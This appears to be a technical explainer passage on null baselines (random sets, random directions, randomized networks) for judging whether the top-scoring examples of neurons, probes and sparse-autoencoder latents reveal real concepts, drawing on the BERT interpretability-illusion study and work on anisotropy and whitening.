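# Null baselines for interpreting the top-scoring examples of learned directions and classifiers

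## What top-scoring examples are and what a null baseline tests

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or an image, into long lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One common method is to pick a quantity inside the network, find the inputs in a data set for which it is largest, and examine them. If the top ten sentences all mention bridges, the quantity presumably has something to do with bridges. A null baseline is a check on this inference. The researcher repeats the procedure in a setting that lacks the claimed property by construction, such as an untrained network or a direction that was not fitted to anything, and counts how often a convincing pattern still appears.

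### Activations, directions and scores

An input's activation at a layer is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each of the layer's units, or neurons. The base version of BERT, a language model from Google, gives each sentence 768 numbers in its final layer, so a data set of sentences becomes a cloud of points in a 768-dimensional space.

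A direction is a vector *v* in that same space, usually scaled to length one. An input *x*'s score on the direction is the dot product of its activation *a*(*x*) with *v*, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *v* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, call this number the projection score. Suppose a layer has only three neurons, and sentence A has the activation (2, 0, 1) and sentence B has (0, 3, 1). On the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), A scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1.2 and B scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 2.4, so B ranks first. On the direction (1, 0, 0), A scores 2 and B scores 0, so A ranks first. The top-scoring examples of a direction are the *k* inputs in the data set with the highest scores on it, where *k* is often 10 or 20.

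The direction (1, 0, 0) in this example is the axis of the first neuron, because the dot product with it equals that neuron's activation. A neuron is therefore a special case of a direction. Researchers obtain other directions by fitting them. For example, a linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as "this text is in French", from the activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a linear map plus a constant, fitted to labelled pairs. The probe's weights form a direction, and the constant shifts every score equally, so it does not change the ranking.

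A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each of its units, called latents, has two vectors. The encoder vector *e* determines when the latent fires and how strongly: *f*(*x*) = max(0, *e* · *a*(*x*) + *b*), where *b* is a learned constant. The latent adds its decoder vector, multiplied by *f*(*x*), to the reconstruction. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or piece of a word). Adding a constant and cutting off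 negative values does not reorder the inputs on which a latent fires, so its top-scoring examples are the inputs with the highest projection scores on its encoder vector.

Templeton and colleagues call these units "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", because recovery methods have not yet established whether the units match anything the network represents.

### From ten examples to a claim

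The usual argument from top-scoring examples has four steps:

1. Score every input in a data set on the chosen direction.
2. Sort the inputs and read the top ten or so.
3. Name the property that these inputs share.
4. Conclude that the direction detects this property.

The first two steps are mechanical. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), a computer-vision paper, describes them for images. The researchers computed one unit's activation on about ten million image regions held out from training, sorted the regions, removed those that overlapped a higher-scoring one and displayed the top ones. Their stated aim was to let the unit "speak for itself". Step 3 calls for judgement. One unit in that paper had both dog faces and arrays of dots among its sixteen strongest regions, and a reader who saw only the dogs would have named it differently.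 For *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), the researchers selected the images that activated each unit most strongly and had crowd workers supply the names.

The method is popular for good reasons. It requires only one pass over a data set and a sort, with no further training. It needs no labels and no prior guess about what the direction might mean, which matters when an autoencoder has millions of latents and nobody can write a labelled test for each. It also shows real inputs, which give at least some idea of the range a unit responds to. An older alternative constructed an artificial image that drives a unit as high as possible, adjusting the pixels step by step. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) criticizes that approach because it depends on a careful choice of starting image and gives no information about the unit's invariances, the changes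 to an input that leave the response unchanged.

The argument can fail at step 4 in two separate ways. Bolukbasi and colleagues began from the same intuition, that a pattern shared by the top sentences would be "an indication that the target neuron had learned to detect this pattern", and then tested it.

First, ten examples cover very little of the ranking. One data set in the BERT study held 164,246 questions, of which ten are about 0.006 per cent. "Detects" ordinarily implies that the score is high when the property is present and low when it is absent, and the top examples are evidence for only part of that. Shi and colleagues discuss a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that responds to words beginning with S but does not activate on "short", where a more specific latent activates instead. Every one of its top examples could begin with S without revealing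 the omission. Templeton and colleagues displayed texts from the top 20 for a latent that seemed to respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, but wrote that more work was needed to establish the interpretation. They then examined whether the concept was reliably present whenever the latent was active, and whether changing the latent's activation changed the model's behaviour accordingly.

Null baselines test for the second problem. The ten inputs may really share a property, but ten inputs chosen along almost any direction would share some property too. In that case, the pattern is real but is only weak evidence about this particular direction.

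### What the comparison measures

Let *p*₁ be the probability that a reader finds a convincing pattern in a direction's top-scoring examples when the direction detects a concept, and *p*₀ the probability that the same reader finds one when it does not. By Bayes' rule, finding a pattern multiplies the odds that the direction detects a concept by *p*₁/*p*₀. If *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₀ is 0.1, the odds rise ninefold. If *p*₀ is 0.8 instead, they rise by a factor of only 1.125, even though the examples look just as persuasive. A null baseline is a way to estimate *p*₀, which a reader cannot observe from the top examples of learned directions alone.

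*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a then-standard analysis. The analysis identified regions of the salmon's brain as responding to the emotional content. It tested so many small regions, without correcting for their number, that some were bound to pass by chance. The paper defines a "dead salmon" in interpretability narrowly, as a full analysis that returns an explanation even though the system it was run on is known to contain no relevant mechanism.

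The analogy is limited because the salmon's apparent emotions were statistical noise, which a correction for multiple comparisons removed. The paper describes that as the easy case and points to harder ones, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights. Patterns in top-scoring examples are often of the harder kind. The sentences at the top of an arbitrary direction may well share a topic, and a stricter significance threshold will not change that. The researcher's mistake is in the explanation of why they share it.

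So the value of *p*₀ depends on what the researcher means by "nothing specific was learned", and each meaning requires its own null.

| Null baseline | What is random | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets of inputs | The choice of the *k* inputs | The data set and the reader | Does selection by score matter at all? |
| Random directions | The vector used for scoring | The trained network, the data set and the reader | Is this direction special? |
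| Randomized network | The network's weights | The architecture, the data set and the method of analysis | Did training matter? |

In a random-set baseline, the reader sees sets of ten sentences drawn at random from the data set, unlabeled and mixed in among the top-scoring sets. This measures the combined effect of people's readiness to see patterns and the narrowness of the data. Ten random questions from a programming forum, for example, will all have programming in common. If a direction's top examples look no more coherent than the random sets, they give the reader no evidence for an interpretation. If they look more coherent, that shows only that the score sorts inputs in some non-arbitrary way, which practically any function of a trained network's activations will do.

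Random directions set a higher bar. Each coordinate is an independent normally distributed number, and the resulting vector is divided by its length, which makes every direction equally likely. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit interventions on activations, notes that this null "preserves nothing but scale" and adds two others that keep more of the learned direction's structure. For comparisons with a sparse autoencoder, one can fill a whole autoencoder with random vectors. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one with 131,072 random encoder vectors, of which only the 50 strongest could fire at a time, so that its latents were sparse like the learned ones. A related option is a frozen baseline, in which part of an autoencoder stays at or near its random starting values while the rest trains. The network under study is still the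 trained one, but the autoencoder has been partly fitted, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

In a random direction, only the weights in the sum are random. The activations being summed come from the trained network and reflect what it has learned about its inputs, so even a random direction can pick out related examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that score highest on single units with those that score highest on random directions, first in a network trained on handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, an image classifier. Both methods produced sets of related images. One random direction in the digit network, for example, favoured digits with a straight upper stroke or a round lower one. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in the individual units. They judged rows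 of pictures by eye, which showed that random directions can look meaningful but not how often they do. Bolukbasi and colleagues later had annotators count, and found patterns along random directions about as often as along BERT's neurons. Coherence along a random direction is thus a property of the trained representation. If a neuron's top examples are no more coherent than those of random directions, the neuron may still carry information, but its top examples give no reason to single it out.

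A randomized network removes the learned representation as well. The researcher keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the whole analysis, including the training of a new probe or autoencoder if the original analysis had one. Any pattern that survives must come from the inputs, the architecture or the method of analysis. Patterns can survive because even an untrained language model computes different activations for different words, so a direction in it can pick out sentences that contain a certain word. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* groups full randomization with other baselines, such as resetting a single block of the network or using a partly trained copy, and each of these isolates a different contribution.

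The three comparisons can give different results, so it matters which one a researcher reports. If a neuron's top examples look far more coherent than random sets of sentences but no more coherent than the top examples of random directions, the network has organized its inputs, but the claim about this neuron is unsupported. If an autoencoder's latents look better than random directions in the trained network but no better than latents from an autoencoder trained on a randomized network, the autoencoder has found structure that was available before the network learned anything. Shi and colleagues likewise say that how to interpret any negative control for an autoencoder depends on which part is random and which part can still be trained.

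The same question arises outside interpretability research when someone uses a classifier's highest-scoring inputs to show what it detects. If the ten posts that a harassment classifier ranks highest are all abusive, this is evidence that it detects harassment only to the extent that random posts from the same collection, or the top posts under an unrelated score, would be less abusive. A similar list could come from a collection full of abuse or from an unrelated score that happens to favour angry posts.

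## Why a random direction can have coherent top examples

A trained network tends to give related inputs similar activations. In a data set of cooking questions and football reports, for example, the cooking questions lie near one another in activation space, and so do the football reports. Along any direction, even a random one, some topic has the highest average score, so inputs on that topic are more likely to be among the top examples.

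### Clusters along a random line

Suppose the inputs form clusters, one per topic. The cluster centres *c* follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ² in every coordinate, written N(0, τ²*I*). Each input's activation is its cluster's centre plus an individual deviation *e*, which follows N(0, σ²*I*). For a unit vector *v* chosen without looking at the data, the projection score is

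*s* = *c* · *v* + *e* · *v*

The first term is a sum of independent normal variables *cᵢvᵢ*, so its variance is τ²(*v*₁² + … + *vₙ*²), which equals τ² because *v* has length one. The centres therefore spread along the line with standard deviation τ, and by the same argument the members of a cluster spread around their centre with standard deviation σ. Neither spread depends on the number of dimensions. Doubling both τ and σ doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking depends only on the ratio *r* = τ/σ.

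The number of dimensions does affect how well separated the topics are in the full space. In 768 dimensions, two centres are typically √(2 × 768) τ ≈ 39τ apart. At *r* = 0.5 that is about 20σ, so a classifier could tell any two topics apart almost perfectly. Along a random line the same topics overlap heavily, because their centres spread only half as widely as the members of a single topic. The clustering that remains along the line is faint but still enough to affect the extremes.

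### A worked example

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 inputs is made up of 100 clusters of 1,000 each, and we read the ten top-scoring inputs. If those ten were drawn at random instead, they would include 0.1 members of any given cluster on average, and the chance that at least three would share a cluster would be only about 1 per cent.

Now rank the inputs along a random direction, with *r* = 1:

1. The centres' positions are 100 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The largest of 100 such draws is about 2.5τ on average, the second largest 2.15τ and the third 1.95τ. With *r* = 1, these are also 2.5σ, 2.15σ and 1.95σ.
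2. Put every centre at its expected place and look for the score that ten inputs should exceed. Adding up the normal tails of all 100 clusters gives a cut-off of about 5.07σ.
3. The cut-off is 2.56σ above the centre of the best-placed cluster. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much with probability 0.0052, so about 5.2 of the cluster's 1,000 members make the list.
4. The second cluster has to reach 2.92σ above its centre and supplies about 1.7 inputs. The third supplies about 0.9. A cluster centred at zero would need a deviation of 5.07σ and supplies about 0.0002.

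A difference of 0.36σ between two centres changes the yield by a factor of three because the normal tail falls steeply at that distance. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other values of *r*. The figures in the last column are approximate and allow for the centres' positions varying from one random direction to another.

| *r* | Share of score variance due to topic | Cut-off for the top ten | From the best-placed cluster, centres at expected places | The same, averaged over random centres |
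|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.1σ | 2.0 | about 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.1σ | 5.2 | about 5 |
| 2 | 80% | 7.4σ | 8.7 | about 7 |

At *r* = 2, the two ways of counting give different results. If the centres are at their expected places, the leading cluster is well ahead and fills nearly the whole list. In practice, the second centre is sometimes close behind the first, so two topics share the list. A reader would presumably still notice one pattern, or perhaps two.

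Even at *r* = 0.5, where topic accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores, the best-placed cluster has twenty times its proportional share of the list. Reading further down the list helps little. At *r* = 1, the cluster supplies about 39 of the top 100, compared with 5 of the top ten. Another random direction will usually put a different topic first, so someone who read the top examples for twenty random directions could conclude that each represents a different topic, such as cooking or football.

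For any data set with topic labels, *r*² can be computed as the variance between topics, summed over all coordinates, divided by the summed variance within topics. The ratio depends on both the network and the data set, so the same network can have a large *r* on a varied collection and a small one on a narrow collection.

### Why the histogram gives no warning

The mathematics of random projections gives little support for using the distribution of a direction's scores to tell whether the direction is informative. Two humps or a long tail in the histogram may not mean that the direction matters, and a bell curve may not mean that it is noise.

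Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Their subject was projection pursuit, the practice of searching for revealing low-dimensional views of a data set. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, showed that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Let *X* and *X*′ be two independent draws from the data in *n* dimensions, suitably scaled. As *n* grows, most one-dimensional projections approach the standard normal distribution exactly when

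‖*X*‖²/*n* → 1 and *X* · *X*′/*n* → 0

This means that nearly all points have the same length and nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. The data themselves can be far from Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a fixed number of points and dimensions, as in any actual data set.

The worked example nearly meets the two conditions. All its points have about the same length, but one pair in a hundred comes from the same cluster, and *X* · *X*′/*n* does not vanish for those pairs. The histogram along a random line is a sum of 100 bell curves, each with 1 per cent of the area. At *r* = 1, they blend into something close to one wide bell curve.

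The top ten can still share a topic, for two reasons. First, the theorem describes the distribution as a whole, and ten inputs out of 100,000 are 0.01 per cent of it, so a projection can be very close to Gaussian in the theorem's sense whatever those ten scores are. Second, and more basically, a histogram shows how many inputs have each score but not which inputs they are, so even a perfectly Gaussian histogram is compatible with a top ten made up entirely of cooking questions. Dümbgen and Zerial caution against believing that data are normal in many dimensions because several projections look normal, and the same caution applies to calling a direction meaningless because its scores look like noise.

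### Inputs with large norms

The cluster model gives all inputs about the same norm, or length. Real activations may vary more in norm, which can severely affect the lists of top-scoring examples.

The score of an input with activation *a* has a standard deviation of about ‖*a*‖/√*n* across random directions. In a collection of 100,000 inputs of equal norm, an input needs a score about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean to enter the top ten, so each input appears on the list for one direction in 10,000. An input with twice the usual norm reaches that score at only 1.86 of its own standard deviations, so it appears for about one direction in 32. An input with three times the usual norm appears for about one in nine. A few inputs with large norms can therefore be among the top examples for many unrelated directions.

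Dümbgen and Zerial also show that if the inputs' norms differ, a typical projection approaches a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. The widest component, which comes from the inputs with the largest norms, supplies the tail. If those inputs also resemble one another, the top examples will look coherent for a reason that doesn't depend on the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a few odd sentences recurring in this way among the top examples for many BERT neurons.

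In language models, the danger is greatest when the researcher ranks single tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces abnormally large activations to the first token of a text and to tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. These activations appear in the early layers, persist through the middle ones and fade in the last, always in the same few coordinates. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B. In a layer of 1,500 units, each coordinate of a random unit vector is typically about 1/39 in size, so an activation of 8,000 adds or subtracts roughly 200 from the score. The contribution is positive for about half of all random directions, and their top ten examples may then all be first tokens or all be full stops.

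### A few coordinates with most of the variance

The cluster model also spreads the variance evenly across directions, so no random direction is privileged. Language models often depart from this assumption. Researchers call the departure anisotropy, but they use the word in two senses. One is that activations tend to point in similar directions. A common measure of this is the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of activations, which is near zero if the vectors point in all directions and near one if they form a narrow cone. The other sense is that a few directions hold most of the variance.

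In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) took four language models and split the cosine similarity of random token pairs into contributions from single coordinates. One to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity. In two layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed over 99 per cent of it. That coordinate had a mean of 180 in the final layer, while the remaining coordinates averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

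A coordinate's variance affects the ranking, but its mean does not, because the mean adds the same amount, *vᵢ* times the mean, to every input's score. If one coordinate in a layer of 768 has a standard deviation 28 times that of the others, on average it contributes about as much variance to a random projection as the other 767 together. With a still larger standard deviation, the score becomes almost a multiple of that one coordinate, and the ranking depends mainly on whether its random weight is positive or negative. A hundred random directions would then produce two top-ten lists with minor variations, and a researcher who counted them as a hundred independent null results would greatly overestimate the precision of the baseline.

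Timkey and van Schijndel also removed one coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer and recomputed the cosine similarities from the other 767. The new similarities explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the old ones. The dominant coordinates responded especially to full stops and to the first position in the text, so top examples chosen largely by these coordinates may share punctuation or position without sharing a subject.

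Newer models vary widely in how many directions hold most of their variance. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 models from five families and counted the principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they hold, needed to cover 98 per cent of the variance. Two were enough at some layers of Qwen3 and SmolLM3, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 and XGLM-4.5B needed 1,702 at the layers compared. Average cosine similarity does not reveal this difference, because it was 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B. In OPT the cone seems to come from a shared mean, which does not change rankings, while at the Qwen3 layer two directions would largely determine the scores along most random vectors. *Model Internal Sleuthing* finds a similar divide. In models with very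 large activations, one or two components explain 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, while other models need hundreds. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which compares the token embeddings of six large models, puts the anisotropy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at about 60 times that of the next model. A researcher therefore has to measure how the variance is distributed at the layer in question.

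When a few directions dominate a space, random projections can also miss structure in it. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a text at these Qwen3 layers. Probes restricted to the dominant components did no better than chance, while probes restricted to the remaining components were 96 to 99 per cent accurate. The top examples of a random direction there would rarely be grouped by language, even though the network encodes language almost perfectly. A low rate of coherence among random directions therefore does not prove that the space lacks structure.

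Deleting the outlier coordinates may remove something the network uses, though the evidence is mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity hardly altered the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked at the last layers of eight more recent models and found between 4 and 36 coordinates per model, out of several thousand, whose values were extreme for at least half of all inputs. Setting these to zero reduced next-word accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent in Pythia-12b and from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in Qwen-14b. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 per cent. In most of the models the outliers pushed predictions towards frequent words, though in OPT-13b and Gemma-9b they made little difference.

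### What centring and whitening change

Researchers often transform activations before analysing them. Centring subtracts the mean activation μ. Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening goes further and rescales along the principal components, so that the variance is one in every direction and different coordinates are uncorrelated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened activation is Σ^(−1/2)(*a* − μ), and its score on a random vector *v* is

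*v* · Σ^(−1/2)(*a* − μ) = (Σ^(−1/2)*v*) · *a* − constant

Ranking whitened inputs along *v* is the same as ranking the original inputs along Σ^(−1/2)*v*, which gives more weight to low-variance directions. Most such transformations are equivalent to drawing the random direction from a different distribution.

| Transformation | Equivalent direction for the original activations | Effect on the top ten |
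|---|---|---|
| Centring | *v* | None |
| Standardizing | *v* with each entry divided by that coordinate's standard deviation | Single high-variance coordinates lose their dominance |
| Removing the top principal components | *v* without those components | Patterns carried by those components disappear |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2)*v* | Every direction has equal variance |
| Dividing each input by its norm | None, since the divisor differs between inputs | Inputs with large norms lose their advantage |

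Centring does not change a dot-product ranking, although it is often the first remedy people propose for anisotropy. It does affect cosine similarity, and it can affect the dot-product ranking if the researcher then divides each activation by its norm. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean brought cosine similarities between words closer to human judgements in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates had exceptionally high variance. Standardizing worked best, and the results of removing top components depended heavily on how many they removed. Dividing by the norm has little effect if the norms are already similar, as in BERT's final layer, where Bolukbasi and colleagues got generally the same top sentences with and without it.

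Whitening can greatly change the baseline rate of coherent random directions, even when the network and inputs stay the same. In the worked example with *r* = 1, suppose the space has 768 dimensions. After centring, the 100 cluster centres span only 99 of them, so all the variance between topics lies in those 99 dimensions, where it is about 7.7 times the variance within topics. The remaining 669 contain no information about topic. Whitening gives all 768 dimensions the same variance. Topic then accounts for about 88 per cent of the variance in the 99 dimensions and none in the rest, so it accounts for 11 per cent along a typical random direction, compared with 50 per cent before whitening. The effective *r* falls from 1 to about 0.36, and the best-placed cluster supplies about one of the top ten examples instead of five.

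Neither rate is correct in general. Whitening treats a direction that is almost all noise the same as one the network uses heavily. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) acknowledges this drawback in training autoencoders. Those trained on whitened activations did better on several measures of interpretability, including a gain of about 7 per cent in how accurately a few latents predict a label, but they reconstructed the activations slightly less well. At the least, learned and random directions should go through the same preprocessing. A covariance-matched null does the opposite of whitening by drawing random directions that favour high variance, as learned directions often do.

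### What the cluster model leaves out

The worked example assigns each input to exactly one topic. A question about the price of football boots belongs to several. Shi and colleagues describe activations as sums of feature directions, *a* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …, where *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* in the input and *wᵢ* its direction. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, in which case some directions must overlap. The score along *v* is then

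*s* = *f*₁(*w*₁ · *v*) + *f*₂(*w*₂ · *v*) + …

For a random *v*, all the weights *wᵢ* · *v* are small and of similar size, and the top inputs combine several features whose weights happen to be positive. Some of the ten may involve football and others prices, with no property common to all of them. A direction aligned with *w*₁ gives feature 1 a much larger weight than most others. The top examples of the two directions could therefore differ more than the cluster model suggests, by an amount that depends on how many features an input has at once.

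Theicture above also assumes that clusters have equal size and spread. A topic with ten times as many inputs supplies ten times as many candidates at any given distance from its centre. Differences in spread matter more. In the example with *r* = 1, an ordinary cluster centred at zero on the line would have an average of 0.0002 members above the cut-off of 5.07σ. A cluster with twice the spread and the same centre would have about 5.6. Because its centre doesn't need to fall far along the line, the wider cluster would take many of the top places for nearly every random direction. A loose category such as badly formatted text might behave like this.

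The representations may not form separate clusters. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that activations in a small neighbourhood lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface, and it cites evidence that no single smooth surface fits all tokens. The top examples for a random direction would then come from wherever a surface extends furthest in that direction. Neighbouring examples would still resemble one another, but the topic would change gradually down the list. The paper also discusses the possibility that word frequency and syntax account for much of the dominant geometry. If so, the top examples for a random direction could have similar grammar or similarly common words, and a reader looking for a shared subject might miss the pattern.

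The cluster model counts inputs from one cluster, but a null baseline requires the rate at which readers report a pattern. If five of ten sentences are cooking questions, one reader may report a pattern and another may not. Some clusters also have no obvious name.

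## Human annotators comparing learned and random directions

Szegedy and colleagues compared units with random directions by eye. For their handwritten-digit network, they printed four rows of top-scoring images for units and four for random directions, and wrote a caption under each row. They claimed that any random direction would look similarly interpretable, but four rows are weak evidence for such a general claim. If only half of all random directions looked coherent, four chosen at random would still all look coherent about 6 per cent of the time, and the researchers do not explain how they chose the ones they printed. They used no independent raters, did not hide which rows came from units, and showed no rows of randomly chosen digits for comparison. In each group, one of the four captions also gave alternatives, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". Captions that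 allow alternatives can fit more sets of images than captions that name a single property.

### The BERT annotation experiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues used counts instead of captions. They ran BERT-base, without further training, on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering data set, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 from online novels. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input, and the researchers used the final layer's vector for that token as the sentence's activation.

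Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences, which were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten picked at random. They recorded whether the sentences shared a pattern and which ones showed it. A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as similar length or a phrase like "coat of arms". Two annotators from a group of six judged each set. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-scoring or random. The researchers don't say whether annotators knew if a top-scoring set came from a neuron or a random direction. The researchers describe the annotation in the first person, which suggests that they did it themselves.

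The table gives the number of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

| Corpus | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia, question answering | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Wikipedia at large | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

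The annotators disagreed about 2 of the neuron sets, 6 of the random-direction sets and 11 of the random-sentence sets. When they found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons, 6.9 for random directions and 5.1 for random sentences. The patterns included programming, population statistics, Olympic facts, legal language, flirtation and very long sentences.

Requiring two annotators to find a pattern makes the random sentences look less suggestive than they would to a single reader. Annotators reported a pattern in 19 of 58 individual judgements on random sentences (33 per cent) and 60 of 66 on random directions (91 per cent). Two annotators also counted as agreeing even if they each found a different pattern.

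The corpus mattered at least as much as the kind of direction. Both annotators found a pattern in all 11 top-scoring sets of sentences from Wikipedia at large, but in 5 of the 12 sets from the novels.

### Neuron 221

The "illusion" in the paper's title refers to how a neuron's apparent meaning changed when the researchers changed the corpus. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A reader who saw only these would conclude that the neuron detects song titles, or perhaps that form of question. In the question-answering corpus, the top sentences began with a date and described events, such as an air battle in September 1940 and plans for a football stadium in June 2006. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pulled a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out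 of a coat.

Wikipedia has many sentences about songs, so those should have scored highest if the neuron detected songs. The researchers write that neuron 221 is not special. They counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

### Why the patterns changed with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the corpora occupy different regions of activation space. A two-dimensional map of the activations showed a separate cluster for each corpus, and a linear classifier could tell the corpora apart with high accuracy. The Quora questions furthest along a neuron's axis may therefore be about songs, while the Wikipedia sentences furthest along the same axis are about dated events. For each neuron, the researchers also compared the range of the ten highest scores between pairs of corpora. The ranges overlapped in 38 per cent of cases.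 In the other 62 per cent, one corpus's entire top ten must have outscored the other's, so someone who pooled the two corpora would see only one of the two patterns.

Separate regions account for the change of pattern but not for there being a pattern in the first place. For that the researchers turn to local coherence, the tendency of similar sentences to lie close together, on which the cluster model in the previous section also rests. They distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept:

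- A global concept has a direction. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more and more sentences about the concept.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction has this effect only inside the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster without a direction. Sentences about mathematics might lie near one another although there is no way to move through the space that makes mathematics steadily more common.

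If annotators were noticing local concepts, the top ten sentences of a "meaningful" direction should be about as close to one another as neighbours in the full space are. To test this, the researchers took each top sentence and computed its dot products with its ten nearest neighbours and with the other top sentences. They made a histogram of each group and measured the overlap of the two histograms *h*₁ and *h*₂, summing over the bins *i*:

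*L* = Σ min(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*)) / Σ max(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*))

This locality score is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. It averaged 0.026 for directions that the annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for the others (*p* = 0.0004). The meaningful directions had the higher average in every corpus, though the difference was less certain in the two Wikipedia corpora (*p* = 0.09 and 0.06). Both averages are close to zero, and their size depends on how finely the histograms are divided, so only the comparison between them is informative. The score also cannot distinguish a local concept from a global one that happens to bring neighbours together. The researchers reply that a global concept cannot explain a direction's pattern if that pattern changes from corpus to corpus.

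A handful of odd sentences that score high on everything could also have caused the illusion. The researchers checked this for the Quora corpus and found it partly true. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1 per cent of questions with the greatest average distance from the others filled 48 per cent of top-ten places. Most activations had a norm of about 14, so these questions probably stand out by their distance from the average activation, which has the same effect as a large norm. But the 7,680 top-ten places contained 4,551 different questions, and the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1 per cent and then the most distant 10 per cent.

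The remaining explanation is that the annotators differed in how readily they reported patterns. Of the six, the one who reported the fewest recorded 0.56 per set, and the one who reported the most recorded 1.6. They did not all judge the same sets, so some of this gap may come from the material, but that alone is unlikely to explain an almost threefold difference. A baseline rate measured with one group of annotators may therefore not hold for another.

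### Directions that kept their meaning

The experiment also produced evidence that some directions in BERT have the same meaning across corpora. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences of a corpus by activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. If the order of the five counts were random, they would rise or fall steadily with probability 2/5!, or 1.7 per cent. In single corpora, the counts did so for between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs. They did so in all four corpora for 1.9 per cent of pairs, compared with the roughly 0.5 per cent expected from multiplying the four separate rates if a pair's behaviour in one corpus were unrelated to its behaviour in another.

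The tokens that changed steadily for the most neurons were largely function words such as "can", "is" and "are". A reader of ten sentences is unlikely to notice that "can" is a little more frequent than usual, so a direction may have a stable relation to the text that its top examples do not reveal. The researchers add that a reader could also miss such a relation if a direction combines ten global concepts, because its top ten sentences might include one for each concept and have nothing in common.

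### How much the parity shows

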